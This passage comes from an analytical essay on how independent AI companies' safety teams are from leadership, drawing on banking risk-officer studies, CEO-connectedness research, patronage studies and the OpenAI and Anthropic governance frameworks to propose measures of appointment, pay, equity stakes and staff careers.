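where each z is one of the variables, rescaled so that all six are comparable, and each w is a weight. The method picks the weights, subject to their squares adding up to 1, that make the index vary as much as possible across the sample. Variables that tend to occur together get large weights. A variable unrelated to the other five gets a small one, even if it happens to be the one that prevents losses. On the other hand, the weights depend only on how banks organise themselves and not on how they fared, so nobody could adjust them to fit the crisis.

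The main outcome is tail risk, the danger of very large losses:

tail risk = −(average return on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in the year).

A year has about 250 trading days, so this covers the worst 12 or 13. If a bank's shares fell by 6% on average over those days, its tail risk was 6%.

Banks with a higher average index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, a higher return on assets and better returns for shareholders. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This held when they allowed for permanent differences between banks, in effect comparing each bank with itself at other times.

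They found no relation between the index and annual share returns outside the crisis. If investors treat AI companies similarly, leadership can't expect a strong safety team to improve share returns until something has gone wrong.

A strong risk department can also mean that a bank has a lot of risk to manage. The index was higher at banks with less capital, larger derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility. Comparing banks with strong and weak departments without adjusting for these differences could easily underestimate the departments' effect. The same applies to comparing AI companies, since the one with the most capable models may need the strongest safety team.

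The index measures the standing of the chief risk officer and the activity of a committee, but not who can dismiss the officer, who sets the department's budget or how often executives overrule the department. At best, it is evidence that rank and attention from the board are associated with lower risk.

### Perhaps cautious banks just choose strong risk managers

A bank with conservative executives may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. The executives' caution would then explain the lower risk, and giving a reckless bank the same officer would not reduce its risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli consider this possibility, which they call the business model channel, and contrast it with a hedging channel, in which banks that plan to take large risks build strong controls to match.

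The two explanations predict different responses to a shock. If banks choose their controls to suit their risks, those that suffer unexpected losses should strengthen their controls or take less risk. If the controls reflect a fairly fixed culture, such banks should be slow to change. The Russian crisis of 1998 provided a test. Banks with high tail risk that year had a lower index than other banks from 1999 to 2009. The index rose across the industry, but it did not rise more at these banks than at others. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that the evidence fits the business model channel better.

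This result makes it harder to use the index as proof that strong risk departments work. Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of any culture that never changes. But a bank that becomes more cautious in a particular year might cut its exposures and promote its risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the average change in the index at peer banks as a source of variation that a single bank's change in caution should not affect. They conclude that changing preferences can't explain the whole relation, but concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Peers may also change together for a common reason, such as pressure from regulators, which could lower risk directly.

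A law that forced some banks to adopt risk oversight offers a cleaner test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate board risk committee with an independent chair. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. In a 2019 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used these rules to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

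Their main comparison was between banks that the law forced to change and banks that it also covered but that already complied in 2010. The estimated effect is

(risk after − risk before, in banks forced to change) − (risk after − risk before, in banks that already complied).

Suppose risk fell by 2 points in both groups. The estimated effect of the new committees and officers would then be zero, because something else must have lowered risk in both. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes the influence of the act's other rules, provided that those rules affected both groups equally.

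Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the size limits. A bank with slightly more than $10 billion in assets should resemble one with slightly less, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a committee. To find enough banks, they included those with $3 billion to $17 billion for the committee requirement and those with $20 billion to $80 billion for the risk officer requirement.

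Neither method showed an effect of risk committees on risk. For chief risk officers, the main comparison gave weak evidence of an increase in risk, while the comparison around the size limit showed no effect. Risk fell strongly after the law passed, but the required posts and committees do not appear to have caused the drop.

The two studies measured different things, so the finding that banks did not become safer when forced to adopt the outward signs of caution supports the objection less than it first seems to. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer as a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole company. By that definition every bank in their sample had one by 2008, so from then on only rank, pay and the committee's qualities could distinguish one bank from another. The law required banks to have the post but could not make the chief executive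 listen to whoever held it.

Ellul and Yerramilli had already raised the possibility that banks appoint risk managers without real power "merely to satisfy bank supervisors". Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for a null result. Another is that committee members and officers may not be good enough to catch serious problems. Balasubramanyan's team could not objectively code whether a committee understood risk, or tell from public biographies whether an officer really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. With only 94 banks, few of them close to the limits, the study might also have missed a modest effect.

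Other research is mixed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, though having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that voluntary risk committees were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks took on more risk, measured by their use of derivatives, after they hired a chief risk officer. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. A company that points to its safety team whenever someone questions a launch may be doing something similar.

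The Cleveland study therefore makes it much less plausible to read the index as showing that any bank would become safer by adding a risk function to its organisation chart, but it doesn't refute the objection. We still don't know whether giving risk managers real power would make a reckless bank safer, because no law has forced banks to do so. For AI companies, the existence of a safety committee should count for very little, and an observer should look at what the committee can do when leadership disagrees.

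### Decision rights at the AI companies

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.1 of its safety chapter asks them to assign responsibility for severe risks at several levels. The board or one of its committees oversees the risks, and executives are responsible for managing them. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and internal or external auditors check it. The monitoring executive may not also run research, product development or another core activity that could create the risk.

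This separation addresses part of the problem, but a chief executive can still choose and dismiss the person who does the monitoring. Given the Cleveland study, the title alone is unlikely to make much difference.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, assigns the oversight required in Europe to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. A parent company normally controls who sits on a subsidiary's board, so this adds less independence than it might seem to. OpenAI still refers readers to an appendix of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it decides on releases.

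That appendix defines OpenAI's leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership makes the final decision on releases and provides the resources for carrying out the framework. It can also act without the group, which the appendix says cannot "filibuster".

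A reasonable argument for that last rule is that without it, a committee could block a release by never meeting, and would not have to defend the decision. But OpenAI already has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, and the power to proceed without the group isn't limited to emergencies.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decision and its reasoning. But the appendix does not require leadership to explain an override to the board, so directors may get an explanation only if they know to ask for one.

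Changes to the rules follow a similar path. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any change to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for the newer governance framework. It presents material changes to the board committee and the Irish board for oversight, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Publication lets outsiders check whether a rule changed shortly before a model that would have broken it.

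By August 2026, OpenAI had changed some decision rights in practice, though it was still rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

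Under this rule, someone who wants to continue has to prove that the alarm was false, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove danger. The rule also lets staff stop work without first persuading an executive. But it covers only incidents that a monitor flags, not the decision to release a model. The research team, which presumably wants its experiment to continue, also takes part in judging the alarm.

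In November OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's life. Reviewers "may" take their determinations to the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The word "may" matters because, if the people running a project can choose whether a determination goes to the group, the group might never see the cases it would have objected to.

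An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on a model together, which gave the officer more power than an adviser. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He had enough standing to disagree with the chief executive, but he also helped lead the research he was supposed to check. The European code's rule on separate duties exists to prevent one person from doing both.

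Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Among other changes, the company weakened its commitment to pause, and it now publishes Risk Reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create. Anthropic set up the trust to protect its public mission, and the trust's members have no financial interest in the company.

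Approval from people who don't profit from the release is a good check here. A company under commercial pressure can argue for releasing almost any model by saying that others will release something similar anyway, and the evidence for that claim lies mostly outside the safety team's own tests. Requiring their approval makes the argument harder to abuse, although they will probably learn about the model mainly from the company that wants to release it.

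Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, 8 July version) also includes plans for outside review of the Risk Reports. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic promises at least one expert, candid and disinterested external reviewer. It also recommends that the whole industry restrict misuse of such models by insiders, including chief executives, but says it can't commit to these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations would limit how a chief executive can use a model but not their power to decide on its release.

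Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to governance and review, and covers the review a model undergoes before internal use. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model and has no salary to lose, but leadership controls how the company trains it, so its agreement is not evidence independent of leadership.

The table lists the two companies' rules. Entries marked 2024 come from a policy Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar, so these entries are a guide to its current rules but may not match them exactly.

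| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2024) |
| What can the board do? | Demand reports and reverse decisions | Approve or refuse, with the trust, if a decision rests partly on marginal risk (2026) |
| Who controls resources? | The chief executive or a delegate | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees their allocation (2024) |
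| What goes on record? | The Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning | A Risk Report with the company's reasons for proceeding, published with redactions (2026) |
| Who can change the rules? | Leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the trust (2024) |

Under these rules, OpenAI's safety advisers have little formal independence from the chief executive, and their main protection is the board's power to intervene. Anthropic's arrangement gives more people a say before a decision takes effect, at least in some cases.

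Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave much less detail in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review and approve its response when a model reached a threshold. Meta left approval of a release to a leadership team. xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. None of these descriptions is enough to work out what happens if an executive approves something the safety staff reject. The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty with Google DeepMind in its 2026 comparison.

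Written rules can also fail when someone uses them, so formal independence helps only if the people who hold the power can use it without losing their positions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

### Protection modelled on independent agencies

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, draws on the design of the U.S. Federal Reserve. A president who controlled the central bank might stimulate the economy before every election. The Fed's leaders therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on its securities instead of asking Congress for money.

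Caputo proposes similar protection for the Safety Advisory Group and for OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. He would protect their members against removal, have the board ratify appointments, and pay for their work from separate funds that don't depend on the company's growth. Both teams would report directly to the board or a similar body.

His argument is as much about what the directors know as about whether they have the courage to act. The board is supposed to check the chief executive, but it learns about dangerous models from groups whose members the chief executive chose. If the Preparedness Team finds a risk and the advisory group decides it isn't a real problem, the directors may never have a reason to ask about it.

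OpenAI has not moved toward Caputo's position on appointments. When he wrote, the chief executive appointed the advisory group in consultation with the board. The 2025 version of the framework leaves appointments to leadership and no longer mentions consulting the board about them.

Caputo accepts that his proposal would slow decisions and take resources from useful products. He also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies, for much the same reasons. He replies that the case for insulation is stronger in a company, because its profit motive can conflict directly with the public interest, whereas a president is at least supposed to serve the public. He still thinks outside regulation would be necessary.

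Protection against removal also protects a head who is incompetent or who follows an outside movement, so "for cause" would have to include poor technical work. Somebody must then judge whether the work was poor, and a chief executive could use that charge against a head whose verdicts were merely inconvenient. Ratification by the board makes the team less dependent on the chief executive only if the board is independent. Directors who want the same launch as the chief executive will ratify the chief executive's candidates.

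Separate funding seems the most useful part of the proposal, because it addresses the problem the Columbia investigators identified. It would be hard to arrange. Money in a reserve account can pay salaries, but a safety team also needs access to unreleased models and a lot of computing power. A company would have to guarantee both, for example by reserving a fixed share of its computing power for tests that only the head of the team can schedule.

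### What distance costs

Independence might leave a safety team secure in its position but ignored. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) studied risk managers in two large British banks over several years and found that they gained influence by building tools that others in the bank came to use, and by staying personally involved in discussions about what the results meant.

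That kind of involvement is difficult from a distance. A risk manager who adapts a report to what executives find useful will probably influence their decisions more than one who works apart from them and just sends a verdict. A study of two banks can show how this happens, but not how often the gain in influence outweighs the loss of detachment.

The same question arises at OpenAI, which recently split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for the change. A central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and its members may be far from the people who know the models best. Many security organisations have made the same change and considered it an improvement.

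The Columbia accident offers some support for that view. The safety staff also knew less than the people they were meant to check, so a protected budget alone would have fixed only part of the problem.

Much of this conflict comes from treating independence as a single quantity. Where testers sit and whom they talk to mostly affect how much they know, while who appoints them, pays them and can dismiss them mostly affects how freely they can report. A company could place its biology testers beside the engineers who build the model and still let the board appoint the testers' head, protect their budget and receive their objections unedited.

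Familiarity would still bias the testers somewhat, but they would not lose their jobs because an engineer's launch slipped. The effect of OpenAI's reorganisation therefore depends more on whether the managers responsible for shipping a system now also decide the testers' promotions than on where it moved the testers.

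## Who hired the staff, what they are paid and where they go next

Staff records contain some information about whom a company actually hired for its safety team and what those people stand to gain, which the rules on who may appoint the team's head don't cover. Anyone with access to hiring dates, pay and later job titles can check them without guessing what a tester was thinking. Researchers in other fields have used such records to measure how far people depend on the chief executive.

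These measures describe the position of the people who give verdicts, so at best they indicate how strongly leadership's wishes are likely to influence those people. They provide no evidence about any particular verdict.

### Executives who owe their posts to the chief executive

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, used a measure that needs only dates:

appointment share = top executives appointed during the current chief executive's tenure ÷ top executives counted.

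They counted the four top executives below the chief executive and calculated the same share for the board's directors. Chief executives tend to choose people who see things as they do, and people tend to feel they owe something to whoever hired or promoted them. Both tendencies could make colleagues slower to object. But closeness could also prevent fraud, since a chief executive who knows his colleagues well may notice early that something is wrong.

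The sample covers 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and contains 309 cases of fraud in which the chief executive was a named respondent. Researchers can't observe fraud that nobody detected. Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated two probabilities together, based on the relation

P(fraud comes to light) = P(fraud) × P(detection, given fraud).

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) reports that companies tended to have more fraud, and to have it detected less often, when the chief executive had appointed a larger share of the top executives and directors. A company whose chief executive had appointed all four top executives was 20% more likely to have a fraud than one whose chief executive had appointed none, and the fraud was 12% less likely to be detected. For directors, the figures were 19% and 14%.

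These two effects partly cancel out in the number of known frauds. Suppose that 10% of companies commit fraud and half of the frauds come to light, so that 5% of companies have a known fraud. If we read Long's figures for executives as relative changes, a full set of appointees would raise the fraud rate to 12% and lower the share of frauds that come to light to 44%. About 5.3% of companies would then have a known fraud. Fraud would have risen by 20%, but known fraud by less than 6%. A loyal safety team could similarly make more bad decisions than an independent one without having many more of them exposed, so counting known failures is a poor way to compare the two.

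A chief executive who already plans fraud might appoint accomplices, so the planned fraud could explain the appointments rather than the reverse. To deal with this, Khanna and colleagues looked at changes caused by deaths. When an executive dies, the chief executive gets to fill a post for a reason unrelated to fraud, and when a chief executive dies, the successor starts with colleagues whom somebody else chose. The relation held when they used only variation from these deaths and from how remote the company's headquarters were. In an earlier summary, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), they also report that only an independent audit committee helped to offset the effect, while other standard forms of monitoring seemed rather ineffective.

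Long doubts whether the results on false accounts still apply, because the large frauds in the sample began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules. Fraud also differs from a lenient safety verdict in a more basic way, since it usually requires several people to cooperate or knowingly ignore it, whereas a committee can misjudge a borderline test result in good faith.

A later study, *CEO Connectedness and Firm Transparency* (Luong, 2024), looked at something closer to a system card. It found that companies were less transparent where the chief executive had ties to members of the audit committee, even after controlling for the chief executive's power and ability. If that carries over, the committee that is supposed to offset the problem loses some of its value when its members are close to the chief executive.

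### Executives who were there first

Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, approached the question from the other side. They call an executive independent if he or she joined the company before the current chief executive took office. The share of dependent executives is then

dependent share = executives who joined the company after the chief executive took office ÷ executives whose joining date is known.

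Sauvagnat (2012), whose thesis contains a late version of the study, describes the data, which cover the best-paid executives of large American companies from 1992 to 2009. The study dated executives' arrival in two ways. One used the joining dates that companies reported, which were often missing. The other treated an executive as new if the person first appeared in the pay database after the chief executive took over. The average dependent share was 27% with the first method and 61% with the second. The samples differ somewhat, but the gap is still wide for two measures meant to capture the same quantity, and their correlation was only 0.47. In nearly half of the company-years with reported dates, the share was based on the joining date of a single executive.

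Even so, companies with a larger share of dependent executives earned less the following year. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets about 0.8 percentage points lower by the first method and 0.5 points lower by the second; the average return was 8.6%. When each company is compared only with itself over time, the result remains statistically significant by the second method but not by the first.

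Acquisitions are more informative here, because each is a single large decision and a chief executive may want the deal for the wrong reasons. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005), an early draft of the same study, divided purchases worth more than $300 million by how independent the buyer's executives were. Four years after the deal, shareholders of buyers with relatively independent executives had lost about 15% relative to a standard pricing model's prediction, compared with almost 30% for buyers with more dependent executives. The companies with independent executives did not make fewer or smaller acquisitions, so they seem to have chosen better or paid less.

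Landier and colleagues think independent executives influence a chief executive's plans without open conflict. Executives who aren't convinced by a plan can work on it half-heartedly or exaggerate its difficulties, so a sensible chief executive proposes plans that will convince them. But their independence can also paralyse a company if they are never convinced.

Poor performance could also raise the dependent share, since a company in trouble often replaces its managers. The share changed before performance did, which is evidence against this explanation. But executives who foresee trouble may leave early, and then the share would rise before performance fell even if it had no effect on performance, and the draft concedes that there is no "smoking gun".

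### An appointment share for an invented team

Suppose a company has a safety team of ten and a chief executive who took office four years ago. Four members joined the company before her. Two of them still have the same jobs, and the other two moved into their present posts after she arrived. The remaining six joined under her.

The dependent share is 60% (6 of 10) by Landier's definition and 80% (8 of 10) by Khanna's, which counts appointments to the current post. A comparison of two companies has to use the same definition for both.

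It is also necessary to know what share to expect if nobody hired for loyalty. If a fraction t of the team leaves each year, whoever they are, and the company replaces them, then after n years

expected share of newcomers = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ.

With turnover of 20% a year, the expected share of newcomers after four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the invented team's 60% is about what ordinary turnover would produce. With turnover of 10% the expected share is 34%, and 60% would need some explanation. That explanation may be harmless, such as growth in the team. If it had only five members when the chief executive arrived, at least half of the present ten must be newcomers.

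In the 2005 draft, mechanical factors accounted for 71% of the variation in the raw share. These were mainly how long the chief executive and the other executives had been at the company, and how many executives arrived in the chief executive's first year. Landier and colleagues therefore subtracted the share expected from these factors and studied the remainder.

This is a serious problem for frontier AI companies, which are young, have grown quickly and often still have a founder in charge. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021, so the share of its safety team hired under the current leader is 100%, regardless of how independent they are. Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, when it was a small fraction of its present size, so the share there can't be much lower.

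Altman's record also shows that a rule applied mechanically can badly misclassify staff. A researcher who counted his tenure from his return in November 2023, after his dismissal, would classify everyone then at OpenAI as independent of him. Yet a few days earlier, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board brought him back.

The date a director joined a board does not show who appointed them. Reed Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025, so by date he counts as a director appointed under Amodei, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed him.

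A better measure for these companies would count the safety team members whom leadership personally chose to hire or promote. It would also help to calculate the share relative to a more recent manager, such as the executive the safety team reports to. If a new research chief replaces most of the testers within a year, when turnover was previously 15%, that is worth asking about even if the founder still runs the company.

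### Political appointees and colonial governors

Governments provide larger samples of people who owe their posts to a superior. In the United States the president appoints some heads of government bureaus from outside the civil service, while career officials run other bureaus. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared the programmes these two groups managed, using scores that the White House budget office introduced under President George W. Bush. Agencies and budget examiners together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which gave marks from 0 to 100 in four categories:

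score = 0.2 × purpose and design + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results.

The first three rounds covered 616 programmes. In the third, the average score was about 63, and the lowest was 14. Programmes under politically appointed chiefs scored systematically lower than those under career officials. Lewis and Nick Gallo later found that appointees who came from the president's campaign did worst (Vanderbilt University, 2013).

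Lewis also looked at why the scores differed. The appointees had more education, more management experience outside government and more varied careers, but none of this was related to the scores. Career officials had spent longer in the bureau they ran and stayed longer as its head, and both of these were related to the scores. So patronage seems to do harm at least partly through lost experience, which would happen even if the appointees had no wish to please anybody. A review from the University of Chicago adds that appointed posts are regularly vacant, which is another explanation that doesn't involve loyalty.

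The scores contain errors, but Lewis notes that random errors only make a difference harder to detect. Errors would matter more if the examiners were systematically harsher on programmes with appointed chiefs. Lewis's web appendix (2011) discusses three further problems. Some data are missing, something about a programme may affect who gets to run it, and some appointees may want their programme to fail. An appointee who wanted that would be loyal and effective but would still get a low score.

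Economic forecasts are a closer parallel to safety verdicts, since people can later compare them with what happened. Lewis cites research on American states which found that the most accurate forecasts came from mixed agencies, where an appointed director led career staff or a career director led staff who could be dismissed at will. He also cites work which found that the president's budget office was more optimistic in some of its longer forecasts than the less political Social Security Administration. But the optimism did not vary with how politicised each agency was, so the difference may have another cause.

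Most of these studies compare different people in different jobs, but Guo Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2018) compares the same person under different superiors. It follows the governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966 and treats a governor as connected to the minister in London if the two shared ancestors, an aristocratic background or the same elite education. Ministers changed during a governor's term, so the same governor could be connected one year and unconnected the next.

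While ministers controlled appointments, connected governors were more likely to get colonies with higher salaries. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. The study compares each governor with himself at different points in his career, which rules out the explanation that connected governors were simply less able. Its main weakness is how it measures performance, since a governor who taxes a colonised population less is not obviously governing it worse, although he is doing less of what London asked of him.

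Both gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. Governors and ministers still came from the same schools and families, but ministers could no longer use their discretion to reward governors. Khanna and colleagues likewise found that ties from appointments had a significant effect on fraud, but ties from earlier jobs, schools and clubs did not. They suggest that people feel less loyalty to a former classmate than to someone who gave them a job.

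A personal tie can even improve appointments. *Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019) studied British Royal Navy officers between 1690 and 1849 and found that those with family ties to the admirals who promoted them did better in battle, on average, than those without. An admiral who had known a young man for years could judge abilities that no examination measured. Some admirals favoured weak relatives, but most didn't. The navy was also regularly at war, so everybody soon learned whether a captain was any good.

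A lenient verdict in safety testing can go uncorrected for years. An AI company may have good reason to hire testers whom its leaders know from graduate school or an earlier job, since few people can do the work well. Such a tie is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, but it is stronger evidence if that leader also controls the tester's next promotion.

### Pay that gives standing and pay that gives a stake

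In their mortgage study, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig used the pay share, which is the risk manager's share of the combined pay of a lender's five highest-paid executives. They studied the American subprime market before 2008, in which lenders made loans to people with poor credit and sold most of the loans to investors. A lender who will soon sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower. Loans were easier to sell if the borrower's credit score was 620 or more, so Keys and colleagues compared borrowers just above and just below that line. These borrowers were nearly identical, so a higher default rate above the line indicates careless lending. Lenders that paid their risk managers a larger share had less of this problem, though they still had some. The measure only works for lenders that publish executive pay, and, as with the bank index, lenders that were already cautious may have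 both paid their risk managers more and taken less risk.

A frontier AI company can't copy the measure unchanged, because so much of its employees' pay is equity. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered a salary of $555,000 plus equity. Granting this person more equity would raise the pay share, which looks like greater standing, but it would also increase what they gain from a successful launch. Cash pay gives standing without creating the same interest in the verdict, so cash and equity need to be measured separately.

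One way to measure the stake is

stake = value of shares held × expected fall in their price after an unfavourable verdict ÷ annual salary.

A tester who earns $400,000 and holds $4 million in company shares would lose $80,000, a fifth of a year's salary, if an unfavourable finding lowered the company's value by 2%. These figures are hypothetical, but valuations sometimes fall by much more. When some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic by about a quarter within a week, someone with $4 million in its shares would have lost about $1 million on paper.

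Shares can encourage caution as well as leniency. A disaster would hurt the price far more than a delay, so a tester who has to hold the shares for ten years has a financial reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for a tester who can sell next month, before the price reflects the risk. When a tester can next sell may therefore matter as much as how many shares they hold.

Employees of private companies can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. After a stock-market listing, employees commonly have to wait around six months to sell, and a safety team's verdict that delays a major model during those months would reduce what they get for their shares. After the wait they can sell more freely, although a tester who knows an unpublished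 verdict cannot legally trade on it.

An observer could therefore record the number of days between each safety verdict and the next date when staff can sell shares. If borderline models pass more often shortly before a sale than shortly after one, staff shareholdings may be affecting the verdicts. Companies may also hurry to release models before a sale, which would produce some of the same pattern, so the observer would have to compare models with similar test results. No published study seems to relate the shareholdings of AI safety staff to their conclusions.

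A company can reduce the problem without cutting anyone's pay. It could give safety staff cash instead of new shares, or let them exchange their shares for a diversified fund. It could also make them wait several years after a verdict before selling their shares, tying their stake to the long-term outcome. But a tester whose savings depend on the company's survival for many years may still be reluctant to put an alarming result in writing.

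### Safety work as a step towards another job

Many companies staff internal audit with people who spend a few years there and then move into management. The auditors learn how the whole business works, and the company gets managers who understand controls. But while they work in audit, they are checking people who may soon be their bosses.

Christ, Masli, Sharp and Wood (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, interviewed heads of internal audit and audit committee members, then compared companies that do and do not rotate staff through internal audit. Companies that rotated staff had lower-quality financial reports, though some forms of additional oversight appeared to compensate. Rotation may not be the cause, because companies choose whether to rotate, and those that use internal audit to train staff may take less care over their accounts in other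 ways.

Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found that outside auditors regarded internal auditors in posts meant to train them for management as less objective but no less competent, and charged their companies higher fees. This fits the distinction between loyalty and incompetence, since the outside auditors were worried about where the internal auditors hoped to go next.

For a safety team, the corresponding measure is

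internal exit share = staff who left the safety team for product, research or management posts in the company ÷ all staff who left the safety team.

If twelve people left a team in two years and six of them went to product teams, product teams alone account for 50% of departures. This figure needs a comparison, such as the same share for the security or legal department. It also matters where the others went, because a tester who can easily find work at an outside evaluator or a university depends less on the goodwill of a product executive.

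OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness both moved to other work inside the company. Aleksander Madry took a research role on AI reasoning in 2024. Obsolete reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 for a hands-on job in healthcare applications. A head of safety who expects to work for the research or product side within two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though nothing in these moves indicates that either man softened a verdict.

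A board with access to personnel files could use a more direct measure. It would take the assessments in which testers disagreed with what leadership wanted and calculate

career penalty = P(promotion | tester favoured leadership's preferred verdict) − P(promotion | tester opposed it).

A value near zero would suggest that objecting doesn't harm people's careers, and a large positive value would suggest that it does, unless the objectors had also done worse technical work. Someone outside the chain of command would have to judge that work. In a team of thirty with a handful of promotions a year, the figure would be very uncertain, and it would take several years to learn much from it.

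Developers also transfer to the safety team. They bring knowledge of the models that a newcomer would need months to acquire, but they may have to assess a model they built. The simplest precaution is to keep them from assessing that model, and an outsider with a list of names and dates could check whether the company did so.

### What an outsider can look up

| Measure | Where outsiders can look | What they still can't find |
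|---|---|---|
| Appointment share | Professional profiles, company announcements, lists of contributors to model reports | Who actually chose each person |
| Pay share | Prospectuses and annual reports, for the top executives only; job advertisements | The safety head's total pay, unless he or she is one of those executives |
| Equity stake | Prospectuses, for directors, top executives and large shareholders; news of share sales | What individual testers hold and when they may sell |
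| Internal exit share | Professional profiles, company announcements | Whether the moves were rewards |
| Career penalty | Nothing public | Promotions and the positions testers took in each assessment |

A stock-market listing makes more information about pay and shareholdings public, but mainly for senior executives. In the United States, a listed company must publish what its best-paid executives earn, and its directors and senior officers must report their own trades in its shares within two business days. If the head of safety is an officer of that rank, outsiders can follow his or her stake almost in real time. They learn nothing from these disclosures about a lower-ranking head of safety or the testers who write the reports. American employers who sponsor foreign workers for certain visas must also file the wage they offer, and the government publishes these filings, but they omit shares.

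Professional profiles can be used to reconstruct a rough appointment share and many of the moves between teams. But people who work on sensitive tests may keep their profiles vague, and those who have left often disclose more than those who stayed. The resulting data would resemble Sauvagnat's, in which the share was often based on the only executive whose date was known.

Companies could fill most of the gaps without publishing anyone's salary. They could report the median value of safety staff's shares as a multiple of their pay, when those staff can next sell, and how many left for product teams over the past two years. For a team of five, even a median might reveal an individual's finances, so a small company would do better to show the figures to its board or to an outside evaluator bound by confidentiality.

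## Pressure on staff and the treatment of dissent

Personnel records can show that a tester depends on leadership, but not whether anyone pressured that tester before a launch. Undue pressure is an attempt to change a verdict by means other than technical argument or evidence. It mostly happens in conversation, so staff are the best witnesses. An observer can ask them about it and track what happens to those who object.

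### Surveys of certifiers, drug reviewers and auditors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf. They apply the FAA's rules but Boeing pays them, which makes them perhaps the closest parallel to an AI company's safety team.

Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to a committee of the House of Representatives, which reported them in 2020. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

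Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The survey is weak evidence that such surveys predict failures, even though it looks like a warning in hindsight. Its percentages describe pressure in general, not pressure over the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, and there is no comparable figure for a manufacturer whose aircraft didn't crash. If 39% is ordinary among people who certify their own employer's products, the result was no reason to worry about the 737 MAX in particular.

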